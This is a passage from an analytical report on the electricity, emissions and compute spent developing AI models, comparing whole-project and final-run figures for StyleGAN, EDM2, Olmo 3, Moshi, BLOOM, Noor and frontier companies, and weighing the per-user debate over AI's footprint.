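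The project had many of the same components as NVIDIA's. One network predicts which parts of a photograph would be under water, and another paints the water. The team trained 18 versions of the first network to find out which of six techniques helped, and concluded that five did. They also trained rival systems for comparison and tuned their hyper-parameters.

Tuning was a particular problem because the loss for the first network sums many terms, with ten weights that set how much each counts. A grid search over five values of each weight would have taken nearly ten million runs. The team tuned them by hand, and found that this worked better than several published methods for setting them automatically.

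Comparing emissions exaggerates the difference in electricity use between ClimateGAN and NVIDIA's StyleGAN2 project, because ClimateGAN ran on a mostly renewable grid. On Texas electricity, StyleGAN2 would have emitted about 44 tonnes of CO2e, 120 times as much as ClimateGAN. Schmidt and colleagues estimate that coal power would have raised ClimateGAN's emissions 50 to 80 times, to between 18 and 29 tonnes. If coal power emits about a kilogram of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, ClimateGAN used roughly 18 to 29 megawatt-hours, or between a seventh and a quarter of the electricity used for StyleGAN2.

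The true gap is probably smaller still, because the ClimateGAN figure leaves out processors, storage and data transfers, while NVIDIA's covers the whole server. Most of the difference in emissions therefore comes from the grid. Schmidt and colleagues give no figure for a single final run, so ClimateGAN's total-to-final ratio cannot be calculated.

### Image generators after 2021

It is unclear how many later image generators came with an account of the whole project. Some published figures cover only the finished models, and for other generators even basic facts are missing. When NVIDIA researchers compared their diffusion models with StyleGAN-XL, a larger GAN from 2022, they could not find its number of weights or computation per image in primary sources and had to estimate both.

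That comparison comes from *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (2023), by the NVIDIA group that built the StyleGAN series. The paper introduces a family of diffusion models called EDM2 and lists the electricity used to train each one. The researchers used 32 A100 GPUs for every run. The table shows the six models that generate 512 × 512 images.

| Model | Weights (millions) | Days of training | Electricity (MWh) | FID |
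|---|---|---|---|---|
| XS | 125 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 3.53 |
| S | 280 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.56 |
| M | 498 | 7.8 | 3.2 | 2.25 |
| L | 777 | 10.2 | 4.2 | 2.06 |
| XL | 1,119 | 9.7 | 4.0 | 1.96 |
| XXL | 1,523 | 9.1 | 3.8 | 1.91 |

The XXL model took less electricity than the L model because it trained on half as many images. The finished models, including four for 64 × 64 images, used about 27 megawatt-hours in total. These figures exclude exploration, so they cannot be compared with the 132, 325 and 225 megawatt-hours of the StyleGAN projects.

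A single trial now takes much more electricity than it used to. The group explored designs on the S model, which takes half as much electricity to train as the L model but three times as much as the final StyleGAN2 network. A project with as many runs as StyleGAN3, all at the size and length of the S model, would use more than 4,000 megawatt-hours.

For EDM2, the group avoided one large search. Diffusion models usually generate images with an average of the weights over the later part of training, and the length of that averaging period strongly affects FID. Researchers normally fix the length before training, so testing another value takes another run. The group instead saved partial averages during training and combined them afterwards to reproduce any length, so each value required only a new evaluation. For the XXL model, generating the 50,000 images for one FID score takes about 3.3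 kilowatt-hours, less than a thousandth of the energy used to train it.

According to the group, some of their graphs took a GPU-month to produce and would otherwise have taken a thousand GPU-years. At the power their training runs drew, a thousand GPU-years would use about 4,600 megawatt-hours, 14 times the energy used by the whole StyleGAN2-ADA project and enough to make the search prohibitive.

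*Matryoshka Diffusion Models* (2023), which covers a different family of image and video generators, reports hardware and time instead of electricity. Its main experiments also ran on 32 A100s. Multiplying steps by seconds per step gives about 29,000 GPU-hours for all the main experiments, or 3.3 GPU-years. Training the 1024 × 1024 text-to-image model took about 12,900 of those hours, in three stages of increasing resolution. At the same power per GPU as EDM2, that model would have used nearly 7 megawatt-hours, ten times as much as the final StyleGAN2 run. These figures also exclude the development runs.

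Whole-project figures exist for recent text and speech models, including Olmo 3 and Moshi, and their ratios are far lower than those of the StyleGAN models. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which covers a Swiss family of language and multimodal models, the logged production runs used about 1.1 gigawatt-hours and the whole project about 5, a ratio of 4.5. At StyleGAN2's ratio of 194, the project would have used more than 200 gigawatt-hours.

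## Energy and compute accounts of language and speech models

The accounts for Olmo 3 and Moshi cover whole projects, as NVIDIA's did for the StyleGAN series, but each project used at least 15 times as much electricity as the largest StyleGAN project. Three older accounts of language models and some company filings provide a comparison. Final training runs took between 4 and 70 per cent of the total, and the share varied partly because the researchers counted different things.

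### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, each in an instruction version that answers directly and a reasoning version that first writes out a long chain of intermediate steps. Morrison and colleagues counted a total of 8.34 million GPU-hours on the institute's Texas cluster. The final runs used 1.49 million of them, and the other 82.2 per cent went to development, including experiments with different mixtures of training data.

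| Part of the project | GPU-hours (millions) | Electricity (GWh) | Emissions (tonnes CO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs | 1.49 | 1.9 | 647 |
| Development | 6.85 | 8.3 | 2,757 |
| Generating training data | 4.87 (AMD chips) | 2.0 | 675 |
| Making the hardware | – | – | 172 |
| Total | – | 12.3 | 4,251 |

The electricity figures for development and data generation are calculated from the emissions and the Texas carbon intensity. Data generation is listed separately because it ran on different chips. The institute used Frontier, an American government supercomputer, to write synthetic training text and to remove prompts that the model already answered too reliably to learn from. This took slightly more electricity than all the final runs combined. Morrison and colleagues applied the Texas carbon intensity even though Frontier is in Tennessee, so the 675 tonnes for data generation are less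 certain than the other operational figures.

The project used 5.6 times as many GPU-hours as its final runs, excluding data generation. Its total electricity use, including data generation, was 6.3 times that of the final runs.

The next table breaks down the GPU-hours on the Texas cluster. Mid-training is a short phase after pretraining that uses carefully chosen text, and its row includes the runs that trained the models to handle longer documents.

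| Stage | All runs (GPU-hours) | Final runs (GPU-hours) | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of answers | 67,000 | 1,900 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, updating the weights | 503,000 | 36,000 | 92.9% |
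| Reinforcement learning, writing answers | 910,000 | 80,000 | 91.3% |
| Total | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 82.2% |

A stage can have a high development share because its final run was small. Fine-tuning on pairs of answers had a development share of 97 per cent but used less than 1 per cent of the computing. Pretraining had the lowest development share but used 2.8 million GPU-hours for development, 41 per cent of all development compute and more than any other stage. Mid-training accounted for another 35 per cent because the team tested many data mixtures, using 39 times as much computing as the final mid-training runs.

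Morrison and colleagues give no separate figure for hyper-parameter searches, so their share of development is unknown. The final runs do include one very small search. The team fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model twice on worked examples of reasoning, with learning rates of 0.00005 and 0.00008, and merged the resulting weights into one model. Each run took about 9,000 GPU-hours. Trying two values of one hyper-parameter used 25 megawatt-hours, about 37 times as much as training the final StyleGAN2 network.

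### Why the reasoning model took 17 times the energy

After the stages that both 32-billion-parameter models share, the reasoning model needed another 98 megawatt-hours of training and the instruction model only 5.7.

| Step after the shared stages | Reasoning model (MWh) | Instruction model (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | – | 0.9 |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of answers | 0.5 | 0.4 |
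| Reinforcement learning, updating the weights | 12.1 | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, writing answers | 85.8 | 3.6 |
| Total | 98.5 | 5.7 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which for Olmo 3 used problems with solutions that software can check.

The reasoning model's answers were much longer, averaging more than 10,000 tokens with a limit of 32,768, and the model also trained for more steps. The GPUs that updated its weights processed 18.7 billion tokens, compared with 564 million for the instruction model. A language model generates one token at a time, with a pass through the network for each, so generating a batch of answers took about eight times as long as the weight update. Generation accounts for 87 per cent of the energy in the reasoning model's column.

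Adding more GPUs to write answers only partly solves the problem, because the update has to wait for the longest answers to finish. The team's software already started a new answer on a GPU as soon as a short one finished, which Morrison and colleagues estimate prevented 54 per cent waste.

The factor of 17 holds only for this comparison. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, the reasoning version took 8.5 megawatt-hours and the instruction version 4.6, a factor of 1.8. The factor of 17 also excludes the fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning, which Morrison and colleagues treat as a shared stage because it improved the instruction model's mathematics and coding too. That fine-tuning took 25 megawatt-hours, and counting it towards both models lowers the factor from 17 to 4.

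The reasoning model's 98 megawatt-hours are only about 7 per cent of the 1,423 used to pretrain the 32-billion-parameter model. But reinforcement learning used 1.41 million GPU-hours over the whole project, and 1.30 million of these went to experiments before its final runs. Those experiments used nearly as many GPU-hours as all the project's final runs combined. Reinforcement learning raised scores by 8 to 13 points on tests of following instructions and by 5 to 6 points on tests of complex reasoning, compared with the stage before it.

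### Moshi

Moshi is a speech model with 7 billion parameters that holds spoken conversations in real time. Kyutai developed it over nine months, soon after the laboratory's founding. The project had four parts:

- Helium, an ordinary language model that supplied the main model's starting weights;
- Mimi, a tokenizer that turns sound into tokens and back;
- the main model, which takes in and produces speech tokens;
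- a data generator, which turned written conversations into speech for fine-tuning.

López-Rauhut and colleagues analysed the laboratory's logs of 3,534 training runs, along with overall totals for Helium. The project used 372 GPU-years of compute and about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and it emitted 319 tonnes of CO2e, which is low for that much electricity because the French grid is low-carbon. These totals exclude data collection, processing and storage.

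| Purpose | Share of computing |
|---|---|
| Designing models and tuning hyper-parameters | 71% |
| Ablations and safety analyses | 11% |
| Failed runs | 10% |
| Debugging | 4% |
| Final runs | under 4% |

The logs do not separate hyper-parameter tuning from design work, so Moshi's account, like Olmo 3's, has no figure for searches alone.

The final runs took about 14 GPU-years, and debugging took 15. Ablations and safety analyses, mostly done after the final model was trained, took about 41, largely because they repeated compute-intensive pretraining. Testing the models during training used another 10 per cent of the compute, which the table spreads across all the purposes. About a quarter of the evaluation part of that went to generating samples for people to judge.

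Of the runs in the logs, 1,472 (42 per cent) failed, for reasons that included bugs, misconfigured settings and poor combinations of hyper-parameters. The team cancelled most of these quickly, so the average failure used only about nine GPU-days, and four used more than a GPU-year. The 80 ablation runs averaged about six GPU-months each. Catching failures even earlier would therefore have saved at most a tenth of the computing, while running the ablations on smaller models could have saved nearly as much by changing only 80 runs.

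About 13 per cent of the runs, each longer than roughly a GPU-month, used 89 per cent of the computing, and 19 runs used 30 per cent.

The longest runs in Moshi's development were attempts at pretraining the main model. Pretraining used about 130 GPU-years, of which the final version took only about 5. Runs of more than five GPU-years made up 43 per cent of the pretraining compute, enough for about ten runs the size of the final one. The assumption that each trial uses nearly as much compute as the final run was therefore false for most of Moshi's trials, but it held for the ones that used the most electricity.

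### Standard and novel parts of Moshi

The total-to-final ratio varied enormously between the parts of the project.

| Part | Final run's share of the part's computing | Total-to-final ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Helium language model | 15.5% | 6.5 |
| Data generator, post-training | 10.6% | 9 |
| Data generator, fine-tuning | 8.2% | 12 |
| Main model, pretraining | 3.9% | 26 |
| Main model, fine-tuning | 2.0% | 50 |
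| Main model, post-training | 0.9% | about 110 |
| Mimi tokenizer | 0.9% | about 110 |

For the main model as a whole, including early experiments that belong to no single phase, the ratio is about 40.

López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute the difference to novelty. Helium is a standard language model, and years of published work show roughly which settings suit such models. Developers can also use scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and training data, to search on small models and predict how a large one will perform. Speech-to-speech models had no comparable body of results, so Kyutai had to find out which designs worked at all, and much of that testing had to be done at full scale. Early experiments with alternative designs used a quarter of the project's computing.

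The data generator is the best evidence for this explanation. It is a variant of the main model that the team trained after finishing the main design, with slightly different post-training and fine-tuning. Its ratios are 9 for post-training and 12 for fine-tuning, compared with about 110 and 50 for the main model. The laboratory, hardware and method of counting were the same, so the ratios most likely fell because the team already knew what worked.

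Helium is weaker evidence because Kyutai supplied only its total development compute and the compute of its final run, not logs of individual runs. If the total leaves out some early or failed runs, the true ratio of total to final-run compute is higher than 6.5.

Design novelty does not explain the tokenizer's ratio well. López-Rauhut and colleagues class the tokenizer with Helium as one of the more standard parts, yet its ratio is among the highest. Its runs were small, so the team could repeat them many times. A high ratio can therefore result from runs that take little compute to repeat, as well as from a new design.

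### BLOOM

BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, was developed by BigScience, a year-long workshop of more than a thousand researchers that ended in May 2022. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) covers everything the workshop ran on Jean Zay, the supercomputer where it trained the final model, but not its work on other machines.

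The final run took 118 days and 433 megawatt-hours, out of 1,163 for the whole workshop. Its share of the total depends on the measure:

- 31 per cent by GPU-hours (1.08 million of 3.46 million);
- 37 per cent by electricity, because nearly two thirds of all the GPU-hours were on older V100s, which draw less power than the A100s of the final run;
- 41 per cent by emissions (50.5 of 123.8 tonnes), once idle power and hardware manufacturing are included.

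Luccioni and colleagues calculated the electricity used from the chips' rated power, but they also measured the power draw of the whole cluster. During training, the cluster drew 200 kilowatts, of which only 109 went to running the code. Another 64 kept the servers switched on, and 27 went to the network, storage and cooling.

Most of the remaining electricity went into other models. A model with 104 billion parameters took 267 megawatt-hours, 61 per cent as much as the final run. Models with one billion parameters took 159 megawatt-hours, nearly twice as much as those with 13 billion, which suggests that the workshop did much of its experimenting at the smaller size. It also released several of the smaller models, so not all of this electricity was purely for development. Luccioni and colleagues compare BLOOM with OPT, a model of almost the same size from Meta, whose developers estimated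 that experiments, baselines and ablations roughly doubled its footprint.

### Noor

Noor, a joint project of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the French company LightOn, produced four Arabic language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*, put the project's electricity use at 59 megawatt-hours. The four main training runs used 41.6 megawatt-hours, so the whole project used only about 1.4 times as much electricity as those runs.

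That ratio is probably too low. Lakim and colleagues calculated the compute for the main runs while the project was still under way, using the formula 6 × parameters × tokens and an assumed speed, so their figure cannot include any large run that crashed or had to start again. The research phase took 16,800 GPU-hours, but it used models of at most 1.5 billion parameters and no more than a fifth of the data, and the researchers expected debugging at full size to take significantly more compute.

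Noor also shows that a phase's share of electricity can differ from its share of carbon emissions. Research and data processing used 22 per cent of the electricity but caused only 4 per cent of the 36.5 tonnes of emissions, because most of this work ran in Luxembourg, where the grid emits 60 grams per kilowatt-hour. Three of the four main models were trained in the United Arab Emirates, where the grid emits 600 grams. Flights between Paris and Abu Dhabi emitted 6.4 tonnes, four times as much as the research phase.

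### The 2025 OLMo study

Later papers cite the Allen Institute's earlier study most inconsistently. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) cites it for the claim that development can account for at least half of the total footprint. The Olmo 3 account also gives the earlier study's figure for development as about half of total compute. López-Rauhut and colleagues, however, cite the earlier study as finding that the final models caused two thirds of the impact, which leaves one third for development.

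In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) found that development used 459 megawatt-hours of electricity and the final training runs used 913. Development therefore used about half as much electricity as the final runs, or 33 per cent of the total, and it caused 34 per cent of the operational emissions.

The share is 41 per cent when measured in GPU-hours (680,000 of 1.65 million). The GPU-hour total probably leaves out a model that the institute trained on LUMI, a supercomputer that runs on hydroelectric power. If all 913 megawatt-hours came from the remaining 970,000 GPU-hours, each GPU would have drawn more power than an H100 can, even after allowing for the building's overhead. The energy and GPU-hour figures are consistent when the LUMI run is excluded.

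The study also defines a final run broadly. Six of its 13 final models were for internal experiments, and the institute never released them. Counting their 84 megawatt-hours as development raises development's share of electricity to 40 per cent.

The share of GPU-hours spent on development therefore doubled between the two accounts, from 41 to 82 per cent, whereas Morrison and colleagues describe a rise from 50 per cent. Emissions grew about fivefold, less than their comparison of 493 tonnes in the earlier study with 4,251 for Olmo 3 suggests. The earlier figure covers only the GPUs and the building's overhead, not the rest of the server. Applying the same factor of 1.74 to both gives about 840 tonnes for the earlier models.

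The researchers logged the power of one server several times a second during each run and scaled the readings up to cover the others. Each GPU drew more than 600 watts during training, but just over 100 whenever the software paused to save a copy of the weights.

### What company finances show

Frontier AI companies do not publish accounts for individual projects, but some disclose what they spend on computing. Denain and Wu compared that spending with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models each company released.

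| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Period | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% |

The spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from documents they filed for their stock-market listings in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each period's spending to models released about a quarter later, since companies pay for a model months before its release. They estimated the number of arithmetic operations in each final training run and converted it to dollars using ranges for chip utilisation and rental prices ($1.50 to $3.00 an hour).

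The uncertainty is large. Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations with random values from these ranges. Each simulation applied the same utilisation and price to every model, so errors in those two numbers do not average out across models. MiniMax's share depends heavily on the cost of its video generator Hailuo 02, which is uncertain by a factor of ten. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 6.4 to 23.5. The 12.2 per cent is a lower bound because the total still includes the research spending behind Hailuo.

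The spending totals are also uncertain. A separate breakdown by Epoch AI puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, about the same as Denain and Wu's figure for twelve months. If the nine-month figure is right, the twelve-month total is higher and the final runs' share is below 22.6 per cent. The breakdown puts Z.ai's spending at $183 million for the first half of 2025, or 85 per cent of the spending in the twelve months that Denain and Wu used. With spending growing that fast, matching it to models released a quarter earlier or later could change the final runs' share considerably. Z.ai's figure also excludes hardware it owns, covering only computing bought from other companies.

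These are shares of spending, not FLOPs. Chips do less work per hour in research than in a final run, because experiments involve more waiting, debugging and failed jobs. If research at Z.ai ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 22 per cent of all FLOPs, compared with 12 per cent of spending. Morrison and colleagues mention the same difference in utilisation but conclude that it would make the gap between research and final runs larger in FLOPs, when it would make the gap smaller.

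Denain and Wu also used the shares to test whether followers need fewer experiments than leaders. A company behind the frontier can learn from published research, train on a leading model's output, or benefit from knowing that something is possible, so it should spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and so is MiniMax's if Hailuo is excluded. Denain and Wu call the result inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the ranges are wide. Moshi's data generator is better evidence that knowing what works saves experiments, though it shows this only within one laboratory.

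### Why the ratios differ

| Project or company | Measure | Total-to-final ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Noor | Electricity | 1.4 |
| OLMo, 2025 study | Electricity | 1.5 |
| BLOOM | Electricity | 2.7 |
| MiniMax | Spending | 4.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 | Electricity | 4.5 |
| Olmo 3 | GPU-hours | 5.6 |
| Z.ai | Spending | 8.1 |
| OpenAI | Spending | 10.4 |
| Moshi | GPU-hours | about 26 |

The ratios differ partly because the accounts cover different work. Noor's ratio cannot include failed main runs, and the 2025 OLMo study counts unreleased models as final. Kyutai was a new laboratory, so Moshi's total includes nearly all the compute it used to learn how to build the model. The Allen Institute had already built several generations of OLMo models, and the Olmo 3 total omits the compute used to develop them. The company figures cover work across all projects, including failed research and unreleased models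 that a project account would normally miss, so their higher ratios may be closer to what developing a model really takes.

Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise between their two accounts to the number of training stages. Each added stage brings its own hyper-parameters and data choices, and Olmo 3 had at least six rounds of development where a pretraining-only project has one. This explains only part of the rise, because pretraining alone has a ratio of 3.2 in Olmo 3, compared with 1.7 for the entire 2025 project, also in GPU-hours. The later stages raise the Olmo 3 ratio to 5.6. The team therefore also ran many more pretraining experiments relative to its final runs than before, and the account does not show why.

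The clearest support for novelty as an explanation of higher ratios comes from within Moshi, but it also fits the differences between models, since the most conventional text models have the lowest ratios and the only speech model has the highest.

The size of the trials matters as much as their number. The 2025 OLMo study lists 813 development runs, which used an average of 0.56 megawatt-hours each. The final run used 157 megawatt-hours for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and 230 for the 13-billion-parameter one. If every trial had used as much electricity as the final 7-billion-parameter run, development would have taken about 128 gigawatt-hours instead of 0.46. For the StyleGAN models, whose trials were much larger relative to the final run, development used hundreds of times as much electricity as the final run.

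## How large the footprint is, and what developers disclose

The developers of the largest models have not published accounts like those for Olmo 3 and Moshi, so outsiders have to estimate how much electricity their training runs use. Estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of two or three.

### The largest final runs

One of the most detailed estimates is for Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI calculated it by multiplying up from the number of GPU-hours.

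| Step | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours on H100s | – | 246 million |
| GPUs at rated power | 0.7 kW | 172 GWh |
| GPUs at average power | × 0.75 | 129 GWh |
| Servers and network | × 2.03 | 262 GWh |
| Whole data centre (PUE) | × 1.2 | 315 GWh |
| Emissions | × 0.49 kg per kWh | 154,000 tonnes CO2e |

Epoch AI rounds the electricity to 310 gigawatt-hours, about 25 times as much as the whole Olmo 3 project used. It assumes the carbon intensity of natural gas because mobile gas turbines supplied most of the power to xAI's data centre in Memphis. The GPU-hours are the weakest number, because Epoch AI inferred them from the training of Grok 3 and from xAI's public statements, which were often vague.

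Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University, gives less than half as much for the same run.

| Model | Year | Estimated emissions of the final run (tonnes CO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 588 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 5,184 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2024 | 597 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 8,930 |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 59,200 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 72,816 |

If Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours, emissions of 72,816 tonnes would work out to 0.235 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, well below the American average. The lower estimate therefore assumes either much less electricity or a much cleaner supply than gas turbines. Estimates for GPT-4 differ at least as much. In *Training AI models doesn't emit that much*, the writer Andy Masley uses 15,000 tonnes, nearly three times the figure in the table, and suggests 40,000 to 120,000 tonnes for a current frontier model.

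Epoch AI also estimates that training Grok 4 consumed 754 million litres of water. Three quarters of this is for on-site cooling, which Epoch AI calculated from an average of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour rather than from measurements in Memphis. A closed cooling loop like the one used for Olmo 3 would avoid nearly all of that on-site water use.

### Training, experiments and use

Running a finished model to answer users, called inference, also takes computing. The available figures on the split between research and inference at OpenAI and Anthropic are for spending.

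| Company | Research and training compute | Inference compute | Research and training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | about $2.7 billion | 60% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion | about $7 billion | 56% |

The 2024 inference figure comes from press reports that Epoch AI collected, and the Anthropic figures come from reports written shortly before the end of the year. The last row is the least reliable because it comes from subtracting a projection of OpenAI's research spending, cited by Epoch AI, from the $16 billion total in press reports.

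Denain and Wu put final runs at 9.6 per cent of research spending. Applied to the 2024 row, that share implies that OpenAI spent about 7 per cent of its computing budget on final runs, 66 per cent on other research and 26 per cent on inference. An estimate covering only final runs or only inference would have missed most of the company's computing that year.

Inference is probably taking a growing share of the footprint. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Stanford HAI's report estimates that inference overtakes training within months of a model's release, but this depends heavily on what people ask the model to do.

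*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the GPU energy of 46 generative models. An ordinary chat answer took 184 joules on average and a reasoning answer 4,625, because reasoning answers were ten times as long and each token took more energy. If a service as large as ChatGPT, with 900 million weekly users, gave each user one answer a day, reasoning answers would take about 128 days to use as much electricity as Grok 4's training, and chat answers almost nine years. These estimates use the Olmo 3 overheads for servers and buildings.

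Most of the models Chung and colleagues tested are much smaller than a frontier model, so the real times are probably shorter. Stanford HAI cites an estimate of 21.9 watt-hours for a medium-length prompt to GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. At that rate, the service would match Grok 4's training in 16 days.

### Data centres and other industries

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency. Grok 4's final training run used about 0.06 per cent of that amount. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the agency projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3 per cent of the world's electricity.

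Data-centre electricity demand grew 17 per cent in 2025 and demand from AI-focused centres grew 50 per cent, while IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts growth in total electricity demand at 3 per cent. Data centres started from a small base, however, and Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that industry, household appliances and commercial buildings still accounted for most of the growth in total demand.

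Stanford HAI cites estimates that AI systems, including their servers and cooling, could draw about 9,400 megawatts by the end of 2024, a fifth of the 47,000 megawatts that all data centres drew, excluding cryptocurrency.

The IEA expects data centre emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, which would be around 2 per cent of emissions from the world's electricity sector. The effect on energy supply will be more visible in some places than others, because data centres cluster together and developers can build them faster than utilities can build power lines.

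### The per-user argument

Masley argues that most comparisons in news coverage are misleading. Journalists have compared training a model with the lifetime emissions of a few cars or the electricity use of a hundred homes. Because hundreds of millions of people use a model, Masley proposes looking instead at emissions per user, or at the emissions from making other products with as many users.

Dividing GPT-4's 15,000 tonnes among 100 to 200 million weekly users gives 75 to 150 grams each, about as much as making one compact disc emits. For a current frontier model, Masley divides 80,000 tonnes among ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users and gets 89 grams each. Making a year's iPhones emits about 12 million tonnes, so 80,000 tonnes is less than three days of emissions from iPhone production.

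The comparison is sound for one final run, but Masley's allowance for development is too small. It uses a median total-to-final ratio of 2.2 from earlier Epoch AI work, whereas Denain and Wu's spending shares imply 4.4 to 10.4. BLOOM's estimated emissions roughly doubled from 25 to 50 tonnes when idle power and hardware manufacturing were included, but Masley wrongly attributes the increase to failed and experimental runs. Luccioni and colleagues put the total at 123.8 tonnes with the workshop's other runs, nearly five times the 25-tonne figure.

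At a ratio of 10.4, the 80,000 tonnes become 832,000, or about 900 grams per user. That is still tiny compared with the 18 tonnes that Stanford HAI gives for an average American's yearly emissions. The higher total equals 25 days of iPhone production instead of three.

A company's total electricity use gives a rougher but more complete estimate of its footprint. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Running at full power for a year, that capacity would use 16.6 terawatt-hours and emit about 6.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide on the average American grid. Research and inference together would therefore emit at most about 7 kilograms per weekly user. The total is about half the emissions from making a year's iPhones, so OpenAI's computing as a whole is significant compared with other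 industries, although a single training run is not.

### Growth, secrecy and local pressure

Critics of the industry are more concerned with the trend than with any one model. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2025), excerpted in Allaway's University of Edinburgh lecture *Sustainability* (2026), argues that scaling up reinforces itself because benchmarks reward larger models, reviewers ask for large experiments, and good scientific practice requires many runs to choose hyper-parameters. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, who wrote the paper, estimate that the number of weights in large models doubles every five months, much faster than hardware improves.

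Allaway also describes the rebound effect, or Jevons paradox, in which a more efficient technology becomes cheaper, people use more of it, and total consumption can rise. The IEA's figures are consistent with this. Energy per AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten a year, yet electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025, partly because newer uses such as video and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text.

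Varoquaux and colleagues cite a 2024 IEA projection that data centres and AI would use more than 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026. The IEA now expects less than that even in 2030. The older projection also included cryptocurrency, but this explains only part of the difference.

The local effects are easier to document. In the United States, developers who cannot get a grid connection quickly are planning their own gas-fired plants, and about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. The IEA calculates that such a plant needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre's demand, because the power supply must never fail and demand varies so much. In AI data centres, demand can swing by more than half of rated capacity within a second. New demand can raise local electricity prices where supply is tight and expensive investment is needed,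 but it can lower average prices where power plants and lines have spare capacity.

Morrison and colleagues, who include Strubell, one of the first researchers to measure the footprint of AI development, say that developers report almost none of these costs and that the costs will grow as training gains more stages. But they reject a common criticism of AI's water use, arguing that it depends on cooling systems and power plants, so regulators should set standards for data centres and electricity generation rather than for AI workloads.

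### Where the two sides differ

Both sides accept that a single training run emits thousands to over a hundred thousand tonnes, that this is small per user of a popular model, and that total training electricity is rising. Masley concedes that training across all models may reach whole percentage points of American electricity use within a few years. The two sides disagree about what to divide the emissions by and about what will happen next.

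Dividing emissions by users works only for models with many users. Olmo 3 emitted 4,251 tonnes over its development, which Morrison and colleagues compare with the yearly electricity use of 847 American homes, the sort of comparison Masley objects to. But Olmo 3 is a research model, and nobody has shown that its audience is anywhere near the size of ChatGPT's. Unreleased models and failed experiments have no users at all. A company such as OpenAI can reasonably count their emissions toward the popular product they led to, but this is harder to justify for the industry as a whole, where many developers train models that hardly anyone adopts.

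The per-user figure is also likely to rise. Masley notes that between GPT-4 and current models, users grew at least as fast as training costs. But ChatGPT's weekly users are already about a ninth of the world's population, so their number can grow at most about ninefold. Training costs would grow ninefold in two and a half years at the rate Masley cites, 2.4 times a year. Better chips would offset some of the increase in electricity. Masley expects the footprint per user to eventually reach roughly that of a piece of computer hardware, and thinks more capable models will be worth it. Critics doubt that they will be, and emissions figures can't settle the disagreement because they don't measure the models' benefits.

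### The 2022 forecast

In 2022, David Patterson and colleagues at Google published *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*. The forecast in the title depended on the whole field adopting four practices that cut emissions: efficient model designs, chips made for machine learning, large cloud data centres, and locations with clean electricity. Patterson's team reported that machine learning had stayed below 15 per cent of Google's energy use for three years.

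Much of the field has adopted measures that reduce training emissions. Frontier developers train on specialised chips in large data centres, and Stanford HAI estimates that leading chips now do about ten times as much computation per watt as those of a decade ago. Efficient model design can also save a lot of emissions. Training DeepSeek V3 emitted 597 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, about the same as training GPT-3.

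The footprint did not plateau, because computing grew faster than efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, while its data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Better chips therefore offset only about a quarter of each year's growth in computing. Stanford HAI estimates that emissions from the most carbon-intensive final training run rose from 588 tonnes for GPT-3 to 72,816 for Grok 4, which was trained using gas turbines, contrary to the fourth practice.

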